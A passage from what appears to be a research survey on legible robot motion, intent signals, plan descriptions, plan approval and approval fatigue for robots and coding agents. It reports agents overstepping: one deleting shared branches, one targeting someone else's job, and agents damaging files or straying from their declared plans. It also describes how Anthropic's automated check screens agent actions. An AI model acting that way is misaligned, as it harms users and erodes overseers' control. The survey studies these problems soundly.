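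The observer model also doesn't account for detours so large that they look absurd. The penalty for the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the probabilities are compared. If the hand swings two metres to the right, the model only assigns a higher probability to cup A, while a real onlooker might decide that the robot is broken or is reaching for neither cup.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit on the path's total cost. To choose the limit, they showed 297 people a dot moving along one of seven paths, ranging from straight to very exaggerated. Scores for early correct guesses rose until the limit reached 40, then levelled off. The expected drop did not appear, apparently because many people guessed in the first moments, before the path became strange.

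In a follow-up, 90 people saw the whole first half of the path before answering. Those who saw the path with a limit of 40 were more confident in their correct answers than those who saw the straight path or the one with a limit of 320. People who saw the most exaggerated path were more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

These tests used passive viewers. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also had people work with a robot on a physical task, and reports that predictable and legible movement improved their performance and made them more comfortable with the robot.

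### Reveal the part of the intention that people need

A pedestrian in a corridor doesn't care which door a robot is heading for. She needs to know on which side it will pass her. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this with 45 people in a hallway two metres wide. Each person walked back and forth placing stickers at the two ends while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot used a different method in each of five trials:

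- no attempt to show its intention, only to avoid collisions
- showing its destination
- showing a passing side chosen at random beforehand
- showing a passing side chosen to suit the person's own movement, for which there were two versions.

Showing the destination did not help because the destination was straight ahead, so the most legible path led directly towards the person. Participants complained that the robot ignored where they were, and they sped up and slowed down more than with any of the methods that showed a passing side. On a nine-point scale, they rated the robot's competence at 4.6 when it showed its destination, 5.1 when it showed nothing, and about 5.7 with either of the two adaptive methods.

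In the adaptive methods, the robot moves to the side the person isn't using, so some of their advantage probably comes from the robot getting out of her way rather than from communication. The method that picks a side at random separates these two effects. People moved more smoothly with it than when the robot gave no signal, so the early signal seems to help by itself, but they rated the robot no more competent. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell the robot's goal did not differ significantly among the five methods.

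Pedestrians often look at their phones. Goyal and colleagues represent this inattention by dividing the costs in the observer model by a number λ (lambda). In the cup example, B wastes 2 more than A, which gives A a probability of 0.88 when λ = 1. For a distracted observer with λ = 4, the probability is only 0.62, and the robot would have to increase the difference from 2 to 8 to bring it back to 0.88. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible movement still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

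A robot arm steered by joystick can help people with limited movement by guessing which object the user is reaching for and taking over part of the work. The user needs to know which object the arm has guessed. If two objects lie in the same direction, she can't tell whether the guess is correct, so she keeps steering. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the arm favour movements that would be likely if the user wanted the guessed object and unlikely if she wanted any other.

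Researchers paused a simulated arm halfway through each reach and asked 20 people which of two objects the system had guessed. With ordinary assistance, 54% of answers were correct, barely better than chance. This rose to 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with highly legible assistance. In a test with 15 people and a real arm, legible assistance reduced joystick effort by 27%, but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

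In the simulation, people found the highly legible version more intuitive than the moderately legible one but no better to collaborate with, and some called it too assertive. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the system is confident and wrong. The user might notice the mistake sooner, but she would also have to overrule a system that takes a larger share of control as its confidence grows.

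### Choose situations and turns that reveal an objective

Legible movement reveals one goal in one situation. To show what a robot values in general, someone has to choose situations where its priorities affect what it does, as with the delivery robot and the patches of mud. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) uses the example of a self-driving car changing lanes. When another car is in the way, whether the self-driving car cuts in or waits shows how it weighs speed against safety.

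The inference works as it does for the cups, with driving styles in place of goals. Suppose a passenger thinks a car is equally likely to be aggressive or defensive. On an empty road, both kinds of car would change lanes in the same way, so watching one leaves her belief at 50%. In traffic, suppose an aggressive car would cut in 80% of the time and a defensive one 10%. After she sees the car cut in, her belief that it is aggressive should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The best clips to show her are those that bring her belief closest to the truth.

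Huang's thesis reports that people in the driving study by Huang, Held and colleagues predicted the car's behaviour better if they saw more *helpful* examples, but not, on average, if they just saw more examples.

Huang applies the same approach to failure. A robot that can't lift a heavy box may just stop, which leaves an onlooker unsure what it was trying to do. Huang's method makes the robot act out an attempt that resembles the successful movement as closely as the obstacle allows. For example, the robot keeps hold of the box while its arm strains upward, and repeats the attempt twice. The onlooker can then see the goal and the reason for the failure, so she knows what kind of help to give.

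Observers learn more from some points on a path than from others. *Evaluating critical points in trajectories* (Li, Scalise and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds. An *inflection point* is a change of direction, such as a robot turning off the grass to follow a path. A *compromise point* concerns the proportions of preferred and less preferred ground that the robot crosses. Demonstrations with inflection points helped people work out which ground the robot preferred and predict its route in new places, but compromise points made understanding worse.

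This is probably because a turn shows a choice at a particular place, while people can only interpret a proportion if they keep count and know what other routes were available. A demonstration of a delivery robot is therefore likely to be clearer if the route has one obvious turn away from the mud than if it crosses a little mud, some gravel and a lot of pavement.

### Act on what a partner believes

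A teammate changes her plan according to what she thinks an agent will do, and the agent can take this into account. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give the example of a person and an agent who must put out a fire without talking to each other. One of them has to fetch an extinguisher and the other has to use a hydrant.

The person is closer to the hydrant. An agent that expects her to go there whatever happens will take the long route to the extinguisher. But if she watches the agent and adapts, it can head for the hydrant and leave her to fetch the extinguisher, which is faster overall. This plan depends on her understanding the agent's movement in time; otherwise, they both end up at the hydrant.

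Yu and colleagues model her belief with the same kind of calculation as for the cups. After each of the agent's moves, she multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely that move would be if the agent had that goal. But they assume she expects the agent to move the way people do, not necessarily efficiently. To model how people move, they recorded 190 people playing a navigation game and trained a network to imitate them. The network predicted 79% of the moves of people it had not seen before, while a model that always took the shortest path predicted 45%.

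In a second experiment, 300 people watched short sequences of moves and guessed which of two goals each player was heading for. When the agents weren't trained to be clear, people were right only 55% to 60% of the time. People guessed more accurately when the agents' training included a bonus for moves that would help the modelled observer infer the right goal. They were most accurate when that bonus used the model learned from human play.

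The main experiment paired each of 400 people with one of five agents in a grid where each player could reach a star or a triangle. The pair earned points only if both reached the same shape without colliding, and nobody told the person which shape the agent would choose. The agent that modelled its partner's beliefs did best. It did significantly better than an agent that modelled only its partner's behaviour (p < 0.0001), and it also beat two agents trained with a varied set of artificial partners.

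Simulations run before this experiment show how much the agent loses if its assumption about the partner is wrong. The figures are average team scores.

| Simulated partner | Agent that models only behaviour | Agent that also models beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the agent seems to intend | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the agent's intention and adapts | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The agent that modelled beliefs gained 0.11 with a partner who paid attention and lost 0.05 with one who didn't. Most people probably pay attention in a small grid with little else to look at, but an operator with 20 robots may be much more like the inattentive partner.

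What a partner believes also depends on what she can see. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, built an agent that estimates what intention its partner attributes to it, using only its own observations and its knowledge of where she is looking. If it moves towards an apple outside her view, it infers that she can't know its goal. An agent needs this estimate to understand a remark like "you can have this one", because the speaker is responding to what she thinks the agent wants.

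The researchers compared the agent's estimates with the judgements of 11 students, but excluded two of them from the analysis for reading an intention into the agent's starting position. The correlation between estimates and judgements was 0.90 when the agent went straight to a visible fruit, but 0.46 when it first approached one fruit and then turned away. In the second case, some people thought the agent had overlooked the fruit, and others began to doubt that it was pursuing anything. An agent that moves erratically may therefore misjudge how it appears to people when they are most confused by it.

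Another approach avoids modelling the observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, add a term to what the agent maximises in training:

expected reward + β I(A; G | S)

The *mutual information* between action and goal, I(A; G | S), measures how much an observer learns about the goal from seeing the agent's action in a given state. If the agent always goes left for one of two equally likely goals and right for the other, each action provides one bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If it goes up in both cases, the action provides no information. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding it.

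In a small grid with goals in the two top corners, the agent that revealed its goal moved sideways first, while the agent that hid its goal went up as far as it could before turning. Both routes were equally short. An observing agent, which had to infer the goal from the other agent's movement, took about 30% longer to reach it when the other agent hid the goal.

No people took part, and the measure assumes an observer who can decode any regularity. An agent could satisfy it by going up only when its goal is on the left, which a trained network would learn to interpret but a passer-by would not. Making a goal clear to people still requires a model of what they expect. The result also shows that changing one sign can make the same technique conceal the goal.

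### Lights, words and sound

Exaggerating a robot's movement doesn't always make its goal clearer. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups in a row, veering to either side would make it look like it is reaching for another cup, so its most legible path is the straight one. A designer may then need a signal other than movement.

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten short videos of the robot turning, setting off, passing someone or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. They then predicted its next action from six options.

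| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Text on the robot | 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than guessing. The high scores for text and speech call for some caution, because picking "turn left" from a list after reading "turning left" shows only that a participant can read the sign. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, and they acknowledge that noise, a poor viewing angle or an unfamiliar language would reduce the advantage of text and speech on a real street.

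Body movement made people more accurate than no signal did, but slightly less confident (an average of 4.2 out of 7, against 4.7). Combining signals that agreed did not improve accuracy over a single spoken or written one. In videos where the signals conflicted, such as when text indicated a right turn while the body leaned left, confidence was still no lower than with no signal, and trust fell only slightly. People might therefore not become wary of a robot with a faulty indicator.

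### Projected paths and headsets

A projector or an augmented-reality headset, which adds images to the wearer's view, can show a robot's intended movement. The system in *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a different image for each kind of intention. A transparent copy of the robot's arm moves to where the real arm will finish, and a bouncing arrow marks where the robot is driving. Green cubes show the planned route, and blue cubes show the next stretch, which the robot keeps recalculating to avoid collisions. If the blue cubes bend away from the green ones, the wearer can tell that the robot has detected an obstacle.

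*ROS2MR* (2026), which presents a tool for displaying planned robot movements, describes a controlled study in which Rosen and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movement would hit something. People were faster and more accurate when a headset showed the movement in the real workspace than when they saw it on a desktop screen. Depth is hard to judge on a flat screen, which may explain much of the difference.

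A headset informs only the person wearing it, so it suits a technician beside an industrial arm better than pedestrians on a street. Everyone nearby can see a projection on the floor. *ReachVox* (2025), which covers displays of where a robot arm can reach, cites a 20-person study in which participants found a projected work zone more plausible than the same zone shown in a headset. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) describes another study, in which people considered projected arrows more socially acceptable than flashing lights. It argues that such studies assume the robot has the person's full attention, which a waiter robot will not have when it approaches a table in mid-conversation.

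### Vehicles and several observers

An automated vehicle has no driver to nod or wave a pedestrian across. Cohen and colleagues mention designs that use lights, surfaces and patterns of movement to show that a vehicle is giving way, is about to set off or will follow a certain path. Such signals are easy to misread. A green light on the front of a car could mean that the car is going or that the pedestrian may go. Spot displayed the text "pedestrian crossing" to show that it would wait, but people could also read this as a warning to drivers.

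Signalling intent is harder when several people see the same signal. If a car displays "cross now" to someone on the kerb, a second pedestrian may take it as permission to step in front of another car that isn't stopping. A message that describes the car's own action, such as "stopping", is safer because it is true for everyone who reads it.

Movement has the same problem, because a path that is clear from one position may not be clear from another. If a robot hand swings to the right, the curve is obvious to someone across the table, but a person looking along the table from the right sees the hand coming towards her and may not notice the curve. In a crowded corridor, moving left to reassure one pedestrian can put the robot in front of the next. A planner could average the legibility score over all the observers, but the average can be high even when one person can't tell what the robot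 is doing. If that person is closest to the robot, the planner should give her more weight or maximise the lowest individual score, and accept a longer path.

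## State the plan in words and ask for approval

A robot can project an arrow to show which way it is about to turn, but it needs words to explain that it will stop to recharge before collecting a parcel. A coding agent also needs words, because it has no body or lights to signal with. Words take time to read, so a designer has to decide which parts of the plan to mention and when. The designer also has to decide how much of the plan a person can change.

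### Mention the steps that set this plan apart

Robots often describe their plans from the first step to the last. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, point out that this ignores what the listener already knows. Suppose a listener thinks a robot is equally likely to be heading for any of four customers. "I will leave the depot" is true whichever customer it is, so it doesn't help her work out which one. If only one of them lives across the river, she can identify the customer from "I will take the bridge."

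The method measures this difference as *information gain*:

gain = log₂ P(step | actual plan) − log₂ P(step)

P(step | actual plan) is the probability that the robot would mention this step given its actual plan. P(step) is the average probability that it would mention the step across all the plans the listener considers possible. Suppose each of the four plans has ten steps and the robot is equally likely to mention any of the ten.

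- A step found in all four plans has a probability of 0.1 under each, so the average is also 0.1 and the gain is 0 bits.
- A step found in two of the plans has an average of 0.05, and the gain is log₂ (0.1 / 0.05) = 1 bit.
- A step found only in the actual plan has an average of 0.025, and the gain is 2 bits, which is enough to pick out one customer from four.

A step that isn't in the actual plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the method never selects a false statement. Strouse and colleagues used a closely related quantity to reward agents for moving in revealing ways.

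To choose a three-step message, the program scores every set of three steps from the plan, picks the best set, and lists its steps in plan order. A ten-step plan has only 120 such sets. Choosing five steps from a 30-step plan would mean scoring 142,506 sets, so long plans need a faster method.

The program also needs the set of plans that the listener considers possible. Persiani and Hellström generate this set with a planner, assuming that the listener knows what the robot can do and expects it to choose efficient plans. A newcomer who doesn't know that the robot can use lifts would need a different message.

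In computer tests on six standard planning problems, the most informative steps were usually those that directly achieved part of the goal. These steps tend to come late in a plan, so describing the plan backwards was consistently more informative than describing it forwards. For the first tenth of the steps, it was as good as the selected order.

Persiani and Hellström then tested the method with ten people and 12 scenarios. In each scenario, a robot in a warehouse had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, sometimes after recharging. Participants read the robot's plan one step at a time, and after each step they chose one of three possible goals or answered that they didn't know. In one example, the forward description began with the robot going to a corridor and then to the warehouse doors, while the informative description began with the two objects and the exit.

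Participants who read the informative order picked the right goal 85% of the time after reading about 20% of the plan, or two steps on average. Those who read the backward order needed half of the plan to do as well, and those who read the forward order needed almost all of it. Participants also reached their first correct answer significantly earlier with the informative order than with the forward order (p = 0.0014) or the backward one (p = 0.04).

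The study was small, and it tested only whether people recognised the goal. Someone who has to meet the robot in the corridor also needs to know what it will do first. A sensible message would give her the goal and then the next few steps in order.

Information gain also doesn't measure consequences. If every route out of the depot blocks a wheelchair ramp, mentioning the ramp gives 0 bits because it doesn't help anyone guess the destination, but the person approving the plan still needs to know about it. A designer should therefore include any harmful or irreversible step in the request for approval, even if it is predictable.

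### Send a message when it is worth the interruption

An agent can treat sending a message as a possible action, with benefits and drawbacks. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, apply this idea to agents that use a language model to do household tasks with a partner. Each partner sees only part of the house, so the agent has to assume things, such as that the cupcakes are in the living room or that its partner has already found them.

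Their program collects these assumptions from the model's reasoning and arranges them in a tree. Each branch combines several assumptions and ends in an action, which may be a movement or a message. The agent takes the action with the highest score:

score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost

The language model estimates how likely the assumptions are to be true and how much the action would help if they are. The cost of a movement depends on its distance, the cost of a message depends on its length, and λ sets how much cost matters.

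Suppose λ = 1. If searching the living room has a likelihood of 0.5, a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, it scores 0.1. If asking the partner has a likelihood of 0.6, a gain of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, it scores 0.2, so the agent asks. The formula has no term for whether the partner is busy. If interrupting her raised the cost of asking to 0.3, asking would score 0 and the agent should search.

Twelve people worked with three versions of the agent in a simulated house. One version sent messages selectively, one sent a message before every physical action, and one never sent any.

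| Messages | Average steps to finish | What participants said in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 72 | The amount of communication was appropriate |
| Before every action | 114 | It interrupted their work, though it made dividing the tasks easier |
| None | 76 | They couldn't tell what the agent was doing, and it didn't feel like collaboration |

The selective version had the highest average ratings on all four questions. Participants rated it significantly higher than the silent version for trust and for acting as they intended, and significantly higher than the talkative version for usefulness and efficiency.

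Sending a message uses up a step, so an agent that must send one before every action is bound to be slow. Comparing the selective agent with the silent one is more informative, and in that comparison the messages saved only about three steps. In tests without people, the selective agent also finished about three steps sooner than a version that could only move (42.8 steps against 45.4). The main benefit of a few well-timed messages in this study was that people trusted the agent more. The messages could also ask for information or give instructions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of announcing a plan.

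### Short commands in a team game

When a team has only seconds to coordinate, a sentence may be too long. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, studied *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. Human players signal to one another by dragging a symbol to a place on a small map, and the researchers let agents send and receive the same kind of message.

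Each command, such as "Come and kill the dragon", specifies where to go, what to do there, and for how long. The program divides the map into 144 squares. It gives every command 20 seconds because people complete about 80% of such manoeuvres in that time. One network learned from human games which commands people send. Another estimates the value of every command the agent has received, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimate.

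Thirty experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, joined teams with three kinds of agent. The opponents were always five agents that did not communicate. The figures are the share of games won.

| Team | Agents without messages | Agents that follow a random command | Agents that follow the most valuable command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
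| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Communication raised the share of wins in every kind of team when the agents chose well among the commands, and lowered it when they chose at random. Players followed 73% to 79% of the commands from agents that chose well, but only 36% to 41% from agents that chose at random.

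The agents told people their plans and also acted on people's requests. Gao and colleagues did not test these two effects separately, so the gain in win rate may come mostly from agents taking good advice.

An agent that accepts a command may still not do what the player asked. It goes to the place in the command, but then takes whatever action its own network rates highest. A player who calls an agent to the dragon could find it fighting an enemy nearby. This probably helps win games, but in other work, an agent that accepts a request should make clear which parts it has replaced with its own judgement.

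### What plan modes let people change

Coding agents usually have more time. Many now have a *plan mode*, in which the agent may read files but not change them until the user has seen and accepted a plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, compared the plan modes of five products in June 2026 with a prototype they had built for Excel. All six let the user switch the mode on and off, ask questions before planning, and show progress while the agent works. They differ in other ways:

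| Product | How users answer questions | Plan stays visible | Users can edit steps directly | Users can run part of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Multiple choice | No | No | No |
| VS Code | Chat | Yes | No | No |
| Cursor | Multiple choice | Yes | No | No |
| Cline | Chat | No | No | No |
| Shortcut AI (spreadsheets) | Chat | No | No | No |
| Excel prototype | Chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

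Suppose a user asks the Excel prototype for a household budget. The agent asks which period the budget should cover and where her income comes from. If she skips a question, the agent makes an assumption instead of asking again, and states it in the plan. The plan has at most seven steps of one sentence each. She can delete an unwanted category of expenses, run the plan up to step 4, and look at the spreadsheet before continuing.

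The researchers used separate agents for planning and for doing the work. A single agent given both sets of instructions had sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still supposed to be planning.

In the study, 24 people who regularly used spreadsheets did one task with plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Half made a budget and a schedule, and the other half used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film.

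| | With plan mode | Without plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Average number of conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Requirements users stated only after seeing edits | 14% | 41% |
| Users very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Plan mode moved the discussion to before the work began, but it didn't make the discussion shorter. The final spreadsheets had similar contents. Participants still preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, especially when they were making something new, but the nine people who gave the most detailed instructions at the start enjoyed the other agent more.

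The agent's questions seem to have mattered more than the editable plan. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and their answers supplied 44% of the requirements they gave in plan mode. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, two edited its steps directly, and six ran part of it. Yet 14 praised being able to edit the steps. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such controls have value even when people don't use them, because they make people feel in control. That feeling could also lead someone to trust a plan she hasn't checked.

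Participants may have preferred plan mode partly because they got a fuller demonstration of it. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to Excel. They compared what the spreadsheets contained but didn't check whether the formulas were right, so the study can't show whether reviewing a plan helps people catch mistakes.

### People accept plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, who used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had faults. Of the four groups of 60 to 64 participants, one could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan, and one could do both.

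Everyone also said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result. He et al. counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. The ranges below cover the four groups.

| Task | Plan | People with calibrated trust | Correct results: watch only | Edit plan | Approve actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 11–27% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
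| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 11–21% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 3–10% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Most people trusted every plan, correct or faulty. The low figures for the faulty plans make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because He and colleagues called a plan faulty if it had any defect. The credit card plan was faulty but still led to the right result 78% of the time for people who only watched, so trusting it was often reasonable.

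The currency task is clearer evidence. Its original plan never worked, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. The user had asked for two exchanges. The plan mentioned both but put them in a single step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one. Nothing in the wording looked wrong. He et al. suggest showing the action the agent would take beside each step, which would have revealed that one exchange was missing.

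Editing improved that plan a little but made the three correct plans worse. Their average quality fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not correct the actions.

Approving actions one at a time helped significantly only on the trip task. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could reject that choice got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% or 6% for those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, people who could edit and approve did about as well as those who only watched (56% and 54% correct), but found the work more demanding.

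GPT-3.5 Turbo is far weaker than the models in current agents, so these error rates are out of date, but people may still find it hard to spot a fault in a well-written plan. Claude Code users often reject plans, and some of the spreadsheet users changed theirs, but both groups may mostly have been expressing preferences, which is easier than noticing that a plan won't work. Even a sound plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, which needs a separate test.

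### Which actions should need approval

Approving a plan doesn't prevent every mistake, so many agents also ask for approval during the task. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It also calls for explicit rules, which may differ, for each of the following: payments, deletions, passwords and other credentials, changes to permissions, and messages to outsiders.

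Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working set of rules. Here a second model does most of the approving, but the same division could determine when to ask a person:

- Reading and searching files needs no approval, because it changes nothing.
- Editing files inside the project needs none either, because the user can review the changes and undo them.
- Everything else needs a check, including commands typed into the operating system, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

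The checking model blocks actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review and affect other people's work. Robots and game-playing agents have no such list, so a low safety margin could trigger the request for approval instead.

A user can make a goal clear without approving the specific action an agent takes to reach it, as happened in two incidents at Anthropic. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent started deleting branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

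Permission rules can miss actions that go beyond the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents sometimes took such actions while staying inside the folders they had permission to use. An approved plan could help, because a program could compare each action with the plan and ask the user only about departures from it.

A person may also want to correct an action instead of just allowing or refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask the person for confirmation or hand over control, so that the person can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. A person would need the second option to correct the amount of a payment.

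### How often people approve without checking

Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing their consequences. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this is often more than people can keep up with, and that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is usually called *approval fatigue*.

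Approval rates alone can't show how common it is, because most of the commands that Claude Code users approve are probably safe. Anthropic's test, in which most of the hired testers let a dangerous command through, is much stronger evidence, and so are users' settings. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approved some commands automatically, and 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

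*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. If a tired user clicks "approve" 50 times without reading the requests, a system that learns from past approvals which actions to allow would learn to stop asking her about those actions.

Accident reports also support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval request didn't give enough information (some reports involved both problems). These counts come only from cases that went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

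An uninformative request typically shows a command but not its effect. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file, which could include code that deletes a folder. A better request would read: "Delete 214 files from the shared folder. There is no backup." *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends showing whether the user can undo an action, and adding stronger warnings or a second confirmation if she can't.

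Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent attempts four dangerous actions in a day. One system asks about five actions, including two of the dangerous ones, and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous actions she sees, or 1.6 on average. Another system asks about 500 actions, including all four dangerous ones, but the exhausted reviewer catches 5% of them, or 0.2 on average. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that the safest number of requests is lower than the number of actions. That number depends on the reviewer and on how well the system picks out the dangerous actions.

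An automated check can reduce the number of approval requests. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. People may choose different settings for different kinds of work, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

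The check also makes mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the check so that a persuasive but false justification can't influence it.

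If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to turn to the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

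## Test whether explanations are accurate and improve joint work

Explanations need separate tests for accuracy and benefit. *Accuracy*, which many papers call fidelity, is whether the explanation is true of the agent, for example whether the agent does what it asked approval to do. *Benefit* is whether people do better with the explanation than without it. Even an accurate explanation may not help, because people may be unable to use it.

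Suppose a delivery robot pauses at kerbs when its battery is low, but its display shows "giving way to pedestrians". In a week's trial with worn batteries, people cross promptly and nobody gets hurt. The false message helped during the trial, but it will do harm as soon as a robot with a full battery drives on. Showing the battery voltage and the threshold for pausing would be accurate, but a pedestrian couldn't use that information to decide whether to cross.

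A single accuracy figure can also mislead. *ReShap* replaces an agent's neural network with a simpler model that people can read. For one LunarLander agent, a decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to choose an action, agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the agent's reward. The tree probably chose differently in states where the choice mattered more, while the regression would make the agent look much better than it is, so it makes sense to report agreement separately for important states.

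### False alarms and missed states

An importance score can mark a state that doesn't matter or miss one that does. A tester can find both errors by rerunning the agent from saved states, as Grushin and colleagues do to measure true criticality. She decides beforehand how large a loss of return makes a state important and which wrong actions to substitute. She then reruns the agent from a random sample of the states the score marks and a separate random sample of those it doesn't.

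Suppose a score marks 1,000 of 10,000 recorded states as important. The tester reruns 100 of the marked states and finds that 60 really are important, which suggests that the 1,000 include about 600 important states and 400 false alarms. She also reruns 200 of the 9,000 unmarked states and finds that four, or 2%, are important, which suggests that the score missed about 180. It therefore marked about 600 of 780 important states, or 77%.

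Four cases are too few for a firm estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%, or from 70 to 450 missed states, so the tester should use most of the reruns on unmarked states. StateMask's fidelity test can't count missed states because it randomises only top-ranked steps. Even a large random sample may contain no example of a very rare danger, so the tester should add situations that an expert has listed.

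### Compare the plan with what the agent does

Researchers can test a stated plan by matching each step to the agent's later actions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write a plan and then work one action at a time. The models could see the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program matched the steps to the log and counted a plan as kept only if every step it could check appeared in the stated order, even if the agent took extra actions in between.

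| Tasks | Runs that kept the plan (range across models) |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 42–68% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |

Agents were least likely to follow long plans in full. On Mind2Web, the model Qwen3.6 fully followed 32% of its plans with four or five steps and 9% of those with eight to ten. This could be simply because longer plans give an agent more chances to deviate. An agent with a 77% chance of carrying out each step would fully follow 27% to 35% of the shorter plans and about 10% of nine-step plans. Reporting the share of steps followed, as well as the share of whole plans, makes short and long plans easier to compare.

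An agent sometimes has good reason to depart from its plan, such as when a file turns out to be missing. The scoring guide in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) therefore also checks whether the agent followed its revised plan. It gives the lowest score to runs that omit, reorder or replace several steps without explanation. Skipping a required step counts as a failure even if it doesn't affect the final answer.

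An agent can also follow a bad plan faithfully. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that a poor plan hurt results more than having no plan. A test should therefore record whether the agent succeeded separately from whether it kept to the plan.

A developer can make a stated plan more accurate by having a program control how the agent carries it out. When Oota and colleagues did this, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The best method on ALFWorld tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so some of the gain on ALFWorld probably came from making more than one attempt.

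### Compare the stated reason with what changed the answer

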